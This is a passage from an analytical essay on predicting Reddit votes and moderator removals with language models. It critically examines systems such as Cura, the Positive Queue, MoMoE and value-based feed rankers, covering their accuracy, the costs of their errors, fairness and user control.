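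The most recent comparison, and the only one here with a model from late 2026, is about clicks instead of votes. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used old experiments in which the news site Upworthy showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article. The task was to pick the headline with the higher click rate.

| Method | Correct out of 2,892 pairs |
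|---|---|
| Open model with 8 billion parameters, prompted | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| The same open model, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than the small model when both were only prompted, so more capable models seem to be better at this. But a simple classifier trained on the clicks beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 2.6 percentage points, and the fine-tuned small model beat it by 14. The prompted small model also favoured headlines phrased as questions, which drew fewer clicks.

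Training helped more with some kinds of behaviour than others. It improved predictions of likes on short videos, the closest of these measures to an upvote, by 20 points on a set of 200 videos. For news clicks, a trained model only tied with a prompted one that had the reader's history. No text-only model did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

These results concern clicks on headlines rather than approval of comments, so they don't establish how well Claude Opus 5.5 would do on VASTU. But they make it less likely that training has lost its advantage over prompting. A better test of prompting would give a current model several hundred of a community's past comments with their scores, instead of the three that Goyal and colleagues gave, and ask for a rating rather than a label.

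### Later comments and whole discussions

A platform would have to use past votes to predict future ones. VASTU doesn't test this, because its training and test comments come from the same nine months of 2016 and 2017. Its models may have learned about the games, elections and running jokes of that period as well as about lasting preferences.

Li and colleagues tested their model, trained on data from 2022, on comments from January 2023, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3%. A simpler model trained on the same votes, but without the attributes or any information about time, fell from 80.9% to 56.2%, not much better than guessing. Communities' tastes are unlikely to have changed so much so quickly, so the models had probably learned a good deal about particular topics and discussions that didn't carry over. The result doesn't refute premise 4, since 69.3% is still well above chance, but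 it is a more realistic guide to what a platform could expect than 84.9%.

A large fall may not be inevitable. Jung and An's model, fine-tuned on headlines that Upworthy tested before October 2014, reached 86.5% on later headlines. But Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random, so luck with timing and position affected click rates far less than it affects Reddit scores. If noisy scores partly explain the fall on Reddit, collecting some votes on randomly displayed comments would also improve prediction.

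VASTU also draws its comments from all over a subreddit, whereas a ranking has to order the comments under one post. Comments on a popular post tend to score higher because more people see them. If posts about cannabis attract many readers on r/science, a model could learn to predict high scores for comments about cannabis. That would improve its AUROC without helping it order the comments under a post about cannabis. Lin and Wei avoid this problem by comparing comments on the same post, and the prompted models they tested were right at most 40% of the time. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate ranking directly. To do so, researchers could sort the comments in whole discussions by a model's predictions and check whether those near the top were the ones that readers upvoted most often when they saw the comments in random order.

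## Using the predictions to rank, reward and remove content

If a model predicts that readers will like a comment, a platform could move the comment up the page, or a moderator could praise its author. Software could also remove comments that resemble those moderators removed before. A model accurate enough for one of these uses may be much too inaccurate for another.

### Ranking before the votes arrive

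Prediction has to improve on counting votes, and the best simple way of counting them is Reddit's "best" order. It ranks comments by the Wilson lower bound, which Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. Miller gives the formula:

lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of votes that are upvotes, n is the number of votes, and z sets how cautious the estimate is. At 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The formula matters most when one comment has a few votes, nearly all of them upvotes, and another has many votes with a somewhat lower share of upvotes.

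| | 10 upvotes, 0 downvotes | 80 upvotes, 20 downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 60 |
| Share of upvotes | 100% | 80% |
| Wilson lower bound, z = 1.96 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Wilson lower bound, z = 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The second comment is far ahead by score and the first is far ahead by share of upvotes, but their Wilson bounds at 95% confidence are nearly equal. The last row uses the constant from Reddit's old public code, which *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) rewrites as a short program. This smaller constant makes the estimate less cautious, so ten good votes count for more.

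With z = 1.96, every new comment starts at 0.21, whatever its quality, because its only vote is its author's automatic upvote. EFavDB's *Ranking revisited* also warns that the method can treat new items badly. A comment that ranks too low gets few views, and so few of the votes that could raise it. Randall Munroe, whom Stack Overflow quotes, expected mistakes to correct themselves because a comment that ranks high on little evidence soon attracts more votes, but this only corrects comments that rank too high. "Best" was supposed to stop the earliest comments from staying at the top, but according to *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), it fails badly at this.

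A prediction could give new comments different starting points. One simple method treats it as a small number of imaginary votes:

estimate = (k × predicted share of upvotes + upvotes) / (k + votes)

Suppose k is 10, and a model predicts 90% approval for one answer about why ice floats and 60% for another. Their estimates start at 0.90 and 0.60. If each answer then receives 80 upvotes and 20 downvotes, the estimates become 0.81 and 0.78. The predictions alone decide the order before anyone votes, but they have little effect on the estimates after 100 votes.

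The two answers won't normally receive the same number of votes, since more people will see the first. If the model underrated the second answer, it may stay near the bottom with three votes while the first collects hundreds. The first answer's high score will then look like a successful prediction, even though the prediction helped cause it. Votes on randomly placed comments would test the predictions more fairly.

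### Cura: choosing whose votes to predict

*Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early system for ranking by predicted votes. An administrator chooses some community members as curators, and Cura predicts whether each curator would upvote a new post. It then calculates the share of curators who have upvoted the post or probably would. If this share passes a threshold (the researchers recommend 50%), the post appears in the main feed, or "frontstage". Otherwise it stays "backstage", where members can still look for it and vote on it.

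The researchers imagine a woman called Alice, whose technology news forum has filled with posts about cryptocurrency. She starts a new forum and makes herself and some of the old regulars its curators. Thinly disguised cryptocurrency scams stay backstage. A story about regulating cryptocurrency moves to the front, because regulation is one of the topics Alice started the forum to discuss.

Cura's model is a small version of BERT, a language model. It takes the curator's username and the post's text, author, community, date and any linked website, and predicts the probability that the curator would upvote the post. It learns from past votes which members tend to agree. Whenever someone votes on a new post, Cura trains the model one step further on that vote and updates its predictions for every curator. Curators therefore don't have to read every post, because the votes of members with similar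 tastes are evidence of what they would think.

The data contained nearly 2 million votes in 18 subreddits, from people who had chosen to make their Reddit votes public. The most active 10% of users had cast 86% of the votes. In training, He and colleagues gave less weight to votes from very active users and to votes that agreed with the majority, so that the model would also learn rarer tastes.

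On a test set with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, Cura predicted 82.0% of votes correctly, compared with 66.0% for a model that predicted the majority's vote on each post. The 82.0% is somewhat inflated. More than half of the data came from r/politics, where accuracy was 84%, while in r/science, r/Jokes, r/technology and r/teenagers it was 76% to 78%. The researchers also split the votes at random, so the model could have trained on other people's votes on the same post. When they tested it on new posts, accuracy was 73.0% at first and rose to 82.2% after ten other people's votes and 92.0% after 20. Few posts in the data had that many votes (the typical post in the main test had one), so the 92.0% applies to unusually popular posts.

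The model was less accurate for people who rarely vote. It predicted 62% of votes correctly for users with one vote in the training data and 73% for those with ten. A community can make all its members curators, which He and colleagues call democratic curation, but each member needs to cast about five votes before the model can learn much. Democratic curation gives influence to some of the quieter members whom a raw score mostly ignores, but not to people who never vote.

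The choice of curators made a large difference to the feed. He and colleagues mixed posts from six political subreddits and predicted what different groups would upvote. The predictions for r/Conservative users had a correlation of 0.84 with those for r/Republican users and −0.34 with those for r/Liberal users. In another test, 20 paid participants saw pairs of feeds and correctly identified the one curated by a particular group 84.7% of the time. Some pairs were easy to tell apart, such as r/worldnews as curated by members of r/india and by members of r/france, because the Indian feed kept mentioning India.

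So a community's choice of curators can visibly change what it sees. But Premise 5, that ranking by the prediction serves the community, also requires that members use the new feed and prefer it. He and colleagues tested Cura only on old posts and votes, so their tests can't show whether members would do so, or whether enough of them would browse the backstage to supply the votes Cura depends on.

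#### The effect on antisocial content

He and his colleagues did measure one likely benefit, by checking how many of 1,500 random posts from r/teenagers broke norms that moderators enforce across most of Reddit.

| Posts | Share breaking a norm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,500 | 5.60% | 4.49% to 6.89% |
| Approved by democratic curation | 3.51% | 2.36% to 5.00% |
| Approved by curators also active in r/LesbianActually | 2.48% | 1.39% to 4.05% |

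The researchers base their claim that curation can halve antisocial content on the last row, which is the best result among four hand-picked groups of curators. Another group might do less well. The improvement from democratic curation is smaller and less certain, because its interval overlaps with the interval for all posts.

Cura achieved this by holding back most posts. The width of the last interval implies that only about 600 of the 1,500 passed. Roughly 70 posts that broke a norm stayed backstage, along with more than 800 that broke none. This would be a very poor record for a tool that removes rule-breaking posts. It is easier to defend in a feed that is supposed to be selective, but to a teenager whose harmless post stays backstage, it may feel much like removal.

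The definition of antisocial content also depended on earlier moderation. The method came from *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), which trained classifiers on comments that moderators had removed and then had crowd workers check what the classifiers found. The paper's norms forbid criticism of moderators as well as slurs and personal attacks.

Later designs leave more of the work to people. In *Burst* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a system from the same Stanford group as Cura, a post is at first visible only to a few trusted friends. People who see it can pass it on to other groups they think would like it, so it reaches a large audience only if members keep choosing to share it. Another design, the Positive Queue, keeps the predictions but gives them to moderators as advice.

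### Finding contributions to reward

Reddit's modqueue collects possible problems, but moderators have no similar place to find contributions they want to encourage. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2026) presents the Positive Queue, which provides one. This browser extension gives each post and comment in part of the modqueue a predicted label, from "Highly desirable" to "Highly undesirable". Moderators can sort and filter by this label, by the actual score or by facts about the author, such as account age. They can then give an award, add the item to a weekly list of the best contributions, or post a reply explaining what was good about it.

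The labels come from a separate model for each subreddit, which predicts whether an item will score in the top quarter or the bottom half. The average AUROC was 0.75 for posts and 0.60 for comments. Accuracy was 77.5% for posts and 73.6% for comments, but always answering "bottom half" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Lambert and colleagues regret the wording of the labels. A moderator might read "Highly undesirable" as a judgement of quality, when it only means that the model predicts few upvotes.

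The researchers contacted 49 moderation teams with more than 2,000 members in total, and five moderators took part. Four had between 6 and 14 years of experience. In a one-hour session, each worked with 105 posts from a subreddit they moderated, looked for two posts and two comments they wanted more of, and rewarded them.

Four of the five moderators used the predictions to sort or filter the posts, but then chose mostly by what the post said, who had written it and what they themselves thought was good. Of the 13 posts they picked, the model had labelled four "Undesirable" or "Highly undesirable". Lambert and colleagues take this as evidence that moderators used their own judgement instead of deferring to the model. It also suggests that the model gave them little help. The two lowest labels cover the bottom 40% of predictions, so 13 posts picked at random would include about five with those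 labels, barely more than the moderators' four, though 13 posts are too few to be sure.

#### When the prediction and the votes disagree

Two of the moderators proposed looking for posts with a high prediction but little engagement, a use that the researchers hadn't planned. One of them called these posts "undervalued gems". r/AskHistorians already compiles a weekly thread of overlooked contributions, and the Positive Queue could speed up the search for them. One moderator said that adding such a post to the weekly list would give it "a second chance at the spotlight".

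Having moderators review posts with high predictions and low scores is a sensible use of a mediocre model, because a wrong prediction wastes only a minute of a moderator's time. The gap can mean that hardly anyone saw the post, or that people saw it and the model mispredicted their reaction. The moderator can usually tell which by reading the post, and the number of views would help too.

One moderator thought that upvotes favoured material people can take in quickly over good contributions that take longer to read. A model trained on upvotes will give those good contributions low predictions, so a moderator who reads only the top of the list will miss them. To find them, moderators would also have to look through some of the content with low predictions, so the ranking would save them less time.

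All five moderators also suggested ways to use the Positive Queue for punishment. For example, sorting by the newest accounts might reveal spam, and a sudden crowd of newcomers in the comments might be a sign of brigading. Two moderators wanted to list the least "desirable" posts first. This is riskier than using facts about accounts, because a post predicted to be unpopular hasn't necessarily broken a rule and could just be a beginner's dull question.

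#### Whether moderators want another job

One moderator estimated that they could put together a weekly roundup in ten minutes with the tool. Another wondered whether moderators should have this task at all. Even a quick task adds to volunteers' workload, and Lambert and colleagues warn that members may come to expect regular recognition.

The moderators liked the weekly list best and had doubts about the public explanations. Several thought these explanatory replies would clutter discussions. One pointed out that members could argue with the reply or downvote it, and preferred a note that appears when a reader points at a symbol beside the comment. Another expected members of their forum to resent being told what "the cops of the subreddit" think is good, but thought a heavily moderated science forum might welcome it.

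A one-hour session can't show whether moderators would keep using the tool or whether it would improve a community. The researchers expect a benefit because of earlier evidence that rewards change what people post later.

### Learning what moderators remove

Models for removal learn from moderators' decisions instead of members' votes. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected the data that much of the later work uses. They saved Reddit comments as people posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits.

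The researchers inferred norms from these comments in four steps:

1. They trained a separate classifier for each subreddit to predict which comments its moderators would remove.
2. They ran every classifier on the removed comments from all the subreddits, to estimate what each subreddit would have done with the others' comments.
3. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers often agreed.
4. They used software to sort the comments that each group would remove into topics, then read examples and described the norm behind each topic.

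The norms fell into three levels. Moderators on most of Reddit removed personal attacks, misogyny, racism and homophobia. Groups of subreddits also had norms against things like personal anecdotes and promotional links. Other norms were specific to a single unusual forum, such as r/AskScience's norm against explaining new discoveries with high-school science.

A few of the norms are hard to defend. Criticising moderators was a violation on most of Reddit, and some groups of subreddits removed comments that only said thanks. The removals show what moderators do, which can include protecting themselves. The data also includes AutoModerator's removals, some of which may not reflect anyone's considered judgement. Moderators who delete a whole argument may also delete harmless replies within it. A model trained on these records will learn to repeat the bad decisions along with the good ones.

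A follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), labelled more than 40,000 of the removed comments with one of eight norms that are common across the site. With these labels, a model can be trained to detect a particular kind of violation instead of predicting removal in general.

*Crossmod* (2019) turned the idea into a tool for moderators. Its designers first interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the shortcomings of existing software. They then built Crossmod, which combines many classifiers trained on different communities' past moderation decisions to find comments that moderators might want to remove. They tested it in a controlled setting that simulated live conversations from two subreddits with over 10 million subscribers. Because the classifiers learn from other communities' decisions, such a tool can help a forum that has no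 long moderation record of its own.

#### MoMoE

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) developed this approach with newer language models in *MoMoE*, short for "mixture of moderation experts". In one version, each expert is a small language model fine-tuned on removals from one of seven subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, r/politics and r/science. In the other, each of five experts specialises in one kind of violation, such as incivility or spam.

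If someone posts a comment in a new board game forum, MoMoE handles it in four steps. "Allocate" gives each expert a weight based on how closely the comment resembles that expert's training data. "Predict" has the chosen experts each predict whether the comment should be removed, and "Aggregate" combines their predictions. If the r/Games expert has a weight of 0.6 and predicts that the comment should stay, while two others with weights of 0.25 and 0.15 predict removal, a weighted vote keeps the comment but a simple majority removes it. "Explain" then uses GPT-4o to turn the record of these predictions into a short summary for a moderator.

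Goyal and colleagues tested MoMoE on 30 subreddits that were not used to train it. They measured F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed with the share of removed comments that the system flagged.

| System | F1 on 30 new subreddits |
|---|---|
| MoMoE, community experts | 0.72 |
| MoMoE, violation experts | 0.67 |
| Best single model trained on all seven communities | 0.66 |
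| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.52 |
| Detoxify, which detects toxic language | 0.38 |

The community experts did best overall, but their results varied more between forums. In the version built on Llama, a family of open models, their F1 scores ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a gaming forum. The violation experts' scores stayed between 0.58 and 0.69.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The main test set probably contained about equal numbers of removed and other comments, since the researchers report results for an unbalanced set separately. With equal numbers, a program that flagged every comment would have an F1 of 0.67. MoMoE is much more useful than such a program if it flags fewer harmless comments, but a score of 0.72 is far below what automatic removal would require, though newer models may do better.

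### What mistakes cost in each use

An F1 of 0.72 could mean that a system catches 72% of the comments that moderators would remove and wrongly flags 28% of the rest. In a forum where moderators would remove 50 of 1,000 comments, it would catch 36 and wrongly flag 266. If software deleted everything the system flagged, it would remove more than seven acceptable comments for each one that moderators would have removed. If it moved the flagged comments down the page instead, fewer people would see the 266 acceptable ones, but those who scrolled far enough could still upvote them. If it sent the flagged comments to moderators, they would have to read 302 comments instead of 1,000.

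The right cut-off for removal depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let L be the harm of leaving up a comment that breaks a rule, and R the harm of removing one that doesn't. If p is the probability that a comment breaks the rule, automatic removal does less harm than leaving it up when

p > R / (R + L)

If wrongly removing an honest comment is nine times as bad as leaving up an off-topic joke, the software should remove a comment only when the estimated probability that it is an off-topic joke exceeds 90%. Leaving up a threat of violence might be four times as bad as wrongly removing an innocent comment, which would lower the cut-off to 20%. Many of the comments removed at that cut-off would be innocent, so it would be better to hide them briefly until a moderator has reviewed them. These cut-offs assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, but the models of approval in the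 VASTU benchmark estimated probabilities poorly.

Mistakes do the least harm when the predictions are used to reward comments. If the Positive Queue suggests a poor comment, the moderator can ignore it. If it misses a good one, the author is no worse off than before, although repeatedly missing the same kind of contributor would be unfair. Ranking mistakes are usually small, but they affect every comment, and readers can't correct mistakes they never see. A mistaken removal affects one person, who may take it as a reprimand, and other members can't object to losing a comment they didn't know about.

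Cura never deletes a post, but its threshold keeps some posts out of the feed that most members see. Ranking with a strict cut-off is therefore closer to removal than to reordering a page, so its designers should be nearly as careful about mistakes as the designers of a removal system.

### Punishing people under unwritten rules

Someone on r/askscience who reads a good answer about why ice floats might reply, "Thanks, that finally makes sense." If a model has learned from other forums that moderators remove comments like this, it could remove the reply even though no rule forbids it. The writer had no warning and has no written rule to cite in an appeal. Many people would call this unjust, however accurately the model predicts what moderators do.

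Human moderators already enforce unwritten norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most of the norms they inferred were not among the subreddits' published rules, and they note that about half of all subreddits have no explicit rules. But a member can ask a human moderator for a reason, and the moderator can admit a mistake. Software also applies the norms to far more comments. With a system such as MoMoE, the norms may also come from a different community. Under one allocation method, the system relied on only one expert model in 73% of cases from the 30 new subreddits, and in those cases it used the r/AskReddit expert more often than any other. Moderation software could therefore remove a comment from a new forum because it resembled something that r/AskReddit's moderators removed in 2016.

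Having a moderator review each case before any action is taken on a comment would prevent many mistakes, provided that moderators disagree with the software's predictions when they are wrong. Participants in Lambert and colleagues' study readily did so, but they were choosing posts to praise and had no long queue to clear. They also tended to accept predictions that matched their own views and to blame the model for those that didn't. Review by such moderators would catch the model's odd mistakes but not the prejudices it had learned from them. For example, a moderator who dislikes criticism will probably approve the removal of a critical comment.

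Explanations might help people to understand and challenge a decision. MoMoE's summaries name the main expert and the suspected violation, and recommend a review when the experts disagree. Goyal and colleagues checked 120 summaries and found that all matched the record of the experts' votes. However, a summary can report the votes accurately even when the votes were wrong, and the researchers didn't test the summaries with moderators. An explanation of a removal also comes too late to warn the person whose post was removed. Lambert and colleagues cite evidence that people who receive an explanation have fewer posts removed afterwards, but that explanations don't reduce removals among onlookers.

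The most convincing answer is to turn inferred norms into published rules before enforcing them. Software could group a forum's past removals by type and show moderators examples of each. For each type, the moderators would then either write a rule or stop removing those comments. Writing the rule down is a useful test of whether they can justify it. They can easily justify a ban on personal attacks, but they might hesitate to publish "do not criticise the moderators". Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that new communities could use the norms they found as starting rules. The same test would help there, since a new forum has no reason to adopt some of those norms, such as a ban on saying thanks.

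Rules for one forum may not suit another. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studied 100,000 subreddits and found that their rules shared common features but depended on the community. Some norms are also hard to put into words. r/AskScience could publish a rule against high-school explanations, but contributors would still disagree about which explanations were too simple. When they disagree about an answer, a moderator could ask for more detail, or the platform could rank the answer lower. Both options require less certainty than removal and give the author a chance to improve the answer.

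## Control by users, by communities and by platforms

A member of r/askscience who dislikes the order of the answers about ice can sort them by "new", vote, write to the moderators or go elsewhere. These are forms of user agency, which is a user's ability to understand, choose and change what determines their feed. Premise 5, that ranking by predicted approval serves the community, would be much less attractive if such ranking took these choices away from members.

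### What inferred values leave to the member

User agency includes knowing what ranks a feed, choosing among rankings, changing a ranking and leaving.

Ranking by score is easy to understand, but most feeds rank posts in less obvious ways. Chan and colleagues recorded r/popular for 11 months and could still say only what its ranking was "likely" to depend on. A platform that ranked by inferred values could tell members that it had trained a model on their votes, but they still wouldn't know which qualities raised a post's rank. Cura, the system that predicts curators' votes, shows members how close each post is to the threshold for the main feed. This helps, but two posts with the same number of upvotes can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because different people upvoted them.

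Ranking by inferred values gives members more choice if the platform offers it beside "best" and "new", and less if it replaces them.

An individual member has very little power to change a ranking based on the community's inferred values. Each local model in the VASTU benchmark, for example, was trained on 4,000 comments. One more upvote would change a comment's label only if its score was right at a cut-off, and changing one label in 4,000 would hardly affect the model.

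Leaving a subreddit takes one click, but the people who answer questions there, and years of old discussions, stay behind.

### The group's judgement and the member's

One objection to this lack of control is that ranking by a community's inferred values replaces each member's judgement of what is worth reading with the group's. Personalised engagement ranking is at least based on predictions of what each reader will do, even if those predictions are badly interpreted.

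One reply is that people choose their communities. Nobody has to join r/AskHistorians, and most people who do presumably want its strict standard of evidence. They accept the forum's judgement much as newspaper readers accept an editor's.

Another reply is that community control is a form of self-government. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes how subreddits already govern themselves through rules and votes, within Reddit's policies. A model trained on votes would extend members' existing power and take some power away from the company.

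A regular on a gaming forum may be tired of in-jokes and come only for strategy advice. Joining the forum showed that they were interested in the game, but it didn't show that they liked the other members' sense of humour. If another forum for the same game had fewer jokes, the reply that users can choose their community would have some force. Otherwise, the regular has to accept the jokes to get the advice.

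Self-government is a better reply, since the regular can vote and argue like anyone else. But people normally accept being outvoted on matters that require a common decision. A forum needs one rule about spoilers, because a spoiler that anyone posts can ruin the game for everyone, but software can show each reader the comments in a different order. A shared order gives members the same things to talk about and helps newcomers learn what the forum is like, which is a reason to make it the default but a weak reason to stop members from choosing a different one for themselves.

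A community may also give control to only a few of its members. In Cura, an administrator chooses the curators, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the influence of members who disagree with the curators. When they curated r/teenagers by the votes of people from r/MensRights, the feed looked clearly different from one curated by people from r/Feminism, although r/teenagers has members with both views. An administrator who chooses the curators has far more influence than any voter. It would be fairer to call this self-government if members elected the curators.

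Both replies are weaker for someone with no comparable community to move to. Suppose a person's language has only one active forum for people recovering from opioid use, and its members mostly upvote reassurance when this person wants blunt practical advice. This person could start a new forum, as Alice did in He and colleagues' story about cryptocurrency, but Alice took some of her old regulars with her, and someone who starts a forum alone has nobody there to ask. Being outvoted in the only available forum is more like being outvoted in one's home town than in a club, so the forum has a stronger duty to leave this person some way of finding the advice.

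### Ranking by values that users choose

Users could instead choose the values used to rank their feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested this with the 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones such as caring and tolerance close together and conflicting ones such as caring and achievement far apart.

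GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. These ratings form a list, v. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), which makes a second list, w. The post's ranking value is the sum of the weighted ratings:

w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

In the researchers' example, a user called Jeanne gives a weight of 1 to values such as caring and dependability and −1 to values such as achievement and wealth. Another user, Jeff, does the reverse. Jeanne later wants to hear about her colleagues' successes, so she raises the weight for achievement, here to 0.5. The posts and ratings in this table are invented.

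| Post | Ratings above 0 | Jeanne | Jeff | Jeanne, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour cooks for a sick friend | Caring 3, dependability 1 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| A nurse wins an award for her work | Caring 4, achievement 5 | −1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| A colleague gets promoted | Achievement 6 | −6 | 6 | 3 |

Jeanne's change moves the post about the nurse's award to the top of her feed. The post about the neighbour falls to second place, although its ranking value has not changed.

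Under the formula, a post that weakly expresses five wanted values, with a rating of 2 for each, gets 10 points, while a post that expresses only one of them, as strongly as possible, gets 6. Posts that contradict a value get a rating of 0, the same as posts unrelated to it. A cruel remark and a weather forecast both get 0 for caring, so raising the weight on caring doesn't separate them.

#### Whether people recognised their own values

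In March 2025, 141 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feeds, and completed a 57-question survey about their values. Each then saw four pairs of feeds, with 20 posts in each feed. In each pair, one feed kept X's order and the other ranked posts by a single value the participant held strongly. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value 76.1% of the time. If participants guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the value in about 52% of cases. They were correct 89.7% of the time for caring, but 62.0% for freedom of action. For one value, avoiding upsetting other people, they did no better than guessing.

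A second experiment, in July 2025, had 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more. Allowing for guesses, recognition fell from about 45% to 23%. Moving still more sliders made little difference. The researchers' main test looked for a steady decline with each extra slider and found no significant trend (p = 0.14). They compared one slider with several only afterwards.

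This matters for user agency because people need to see what a setting does before they can change it sensibly. Most participants apparently couldn't see this when several values were involved.

The researchers also compared the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds with X's order, for the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds, compared with 50% by chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The result is weaker evidence than this conclusion needs, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. X's algorithm had also selected all the posts, so the sliders could only reorder them.

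There is better evidence that people used the sliders thoughtfully. Their settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their answers to the values survey. But the experiments measured whether people could recognise a value-ranked feed, not whether they preferred it.

A community could use the same formula and let members vote on the weights. The cycling forum might give personal security a high weight and pleasure a low one, which would put the brake recall above the pun. Members could read the weights, argue about them and change them, none of which is easy with a model trained on upvotes. But Schwartz's 19 values are too general for some forums. For example, none of them would help r/AskHistorians find well-sourced answers.

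### Readers disagree about what a post expresses

A weight on "caring" is useful only if the model applies that label roughly as users would. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for the same 19 values. Participants were first trained on what the values meant and had to pass a short test. Even so, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201. For example, the raters of a post pointing out that some disabilities are invisible all agreed that it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed considerably about humility.

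This measure overstates disagreement. Most ratings are 0, so if two readers each see one value in a post, but different ones, the correlation is slightly negative even though they agree about the other 17 values. Differences in points are easier to interpret. On the scale from 0 to 6, one person's ratings for humility and for caring typically differed from the average of the others by 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 for personal security. The figure for personal security may be lower partly because few posts had anything to do with it.

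For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict how they would rate posts for it.

Models had the same difficulty, as these average correlations with an individual reader's ratings show.

| Compared with the reader's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without further training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
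| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The individual adjustment used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. It helped, but few people will answer 25 questions before reading their feed.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders let users set every weight themselves, but GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, judged which values the posts expressed. Two users who both ask for more caring therefore get posts that fit the model's idea of caring, which may match neither of theirs. A community that voted for more caring could have a similar problem, because its members might agree on the word but disagree about which posts are caring. Members of one forum might agree more than Epstein and colleagues' participants did, since they share its slang and know its history, whereas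 the participants were rating posts from strangers' feeds.

### Descriptions, buttons and custom feeds

Most tools people now have for controlling their feeds remove harmful content, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). Several newer systems also let people choose what to rank higher.

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for X with a larger library of values. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lets people describe a feed in ordinary language, and *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) puts controls beside the posts. Both run on Bluesky, a social network where outsiders can build feeds for other people to use. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a public feed by the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta that also runs on Bluesky.

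| System | What users set | Where the posts come from | People using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria | Which of 78 values to raise or lower | X's own feed | 12 and 257, in two studies |
| Bonsai | A written description, which they can then edit | Bluesky accounts, feeds and searches | 15, for at least a week |
| PILOT | Buttons on posts, filters, weights and written requests | Bluesky feeds and lists | 7 and 10, in two studies |
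| MySky | Sliders for sources and for ranking | Posts from across Bluesky | Over 60,000 a day |

Alexandria's designers started with 145 values from six earlier lists, including the survey of Reddit communities by Weld and colleagues. They dropped those that can't apply to a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared together. The resulting library includes qualities specific to social media, such as humour, which Schwartz's 19 values lack. In the larger study, people could express what they wanted more precisely with the full library than with one of the original lists. The classifier agreed with human readers 81.2% of the time about whether a value was present. A long list makes the right value easier to find, but combinations of values are still hard to recognise.

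In Bonsai, a language model turns the user's description of a feed into a list of sources and instructions about what to include or leave out. One person asked for their usual timeline without any mention of the United States. People in the study, nearly all of them academics, made 36 feeds. Independent readers judged 70% of the sampled posts relevant to the feed author's request. Some participants were relieved that they could like or reply to a post without causing an algorithm to show them more of the same.

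The difficulty was the effort users had to put into their feeds. Four of the 15 participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes and were satisfied. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up on them or started again with a different one. One participant wanted more control without more effort, telling El Malki and colleagues, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control".

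PILOT's results suggest that more controls don't necessarily mean more work for users. Ten people compared a version that had only buttons for reacting to a post with two more elaborate versions, and several found one of the simpler versions more demanding. Buttons don't record why someone reacted, so if a user presses "show less" on a joke about landlords, the system may infer that they dislike posts about housing. Seven participants encountered a mistaken inference of this kind. Filters and an editable list of preferences let them see and correct such mistakes. Goyal and colleagues also warn of "preference debt", which builds up when quick reactions leave behind rules that no longer match what the user wants and that someone has to clean up later.

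Users can also save effort by using a feed that someone else has made. Bluesky's custom feeds allow this, but their creators then have to do the work. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) reports that creators check statistics, update the feed's rules, moderate posts and answer complaints. Feeds that try to build a community need the most attention. Some creators also complain that Bluesky does a poor job of helping people find custom feeds.

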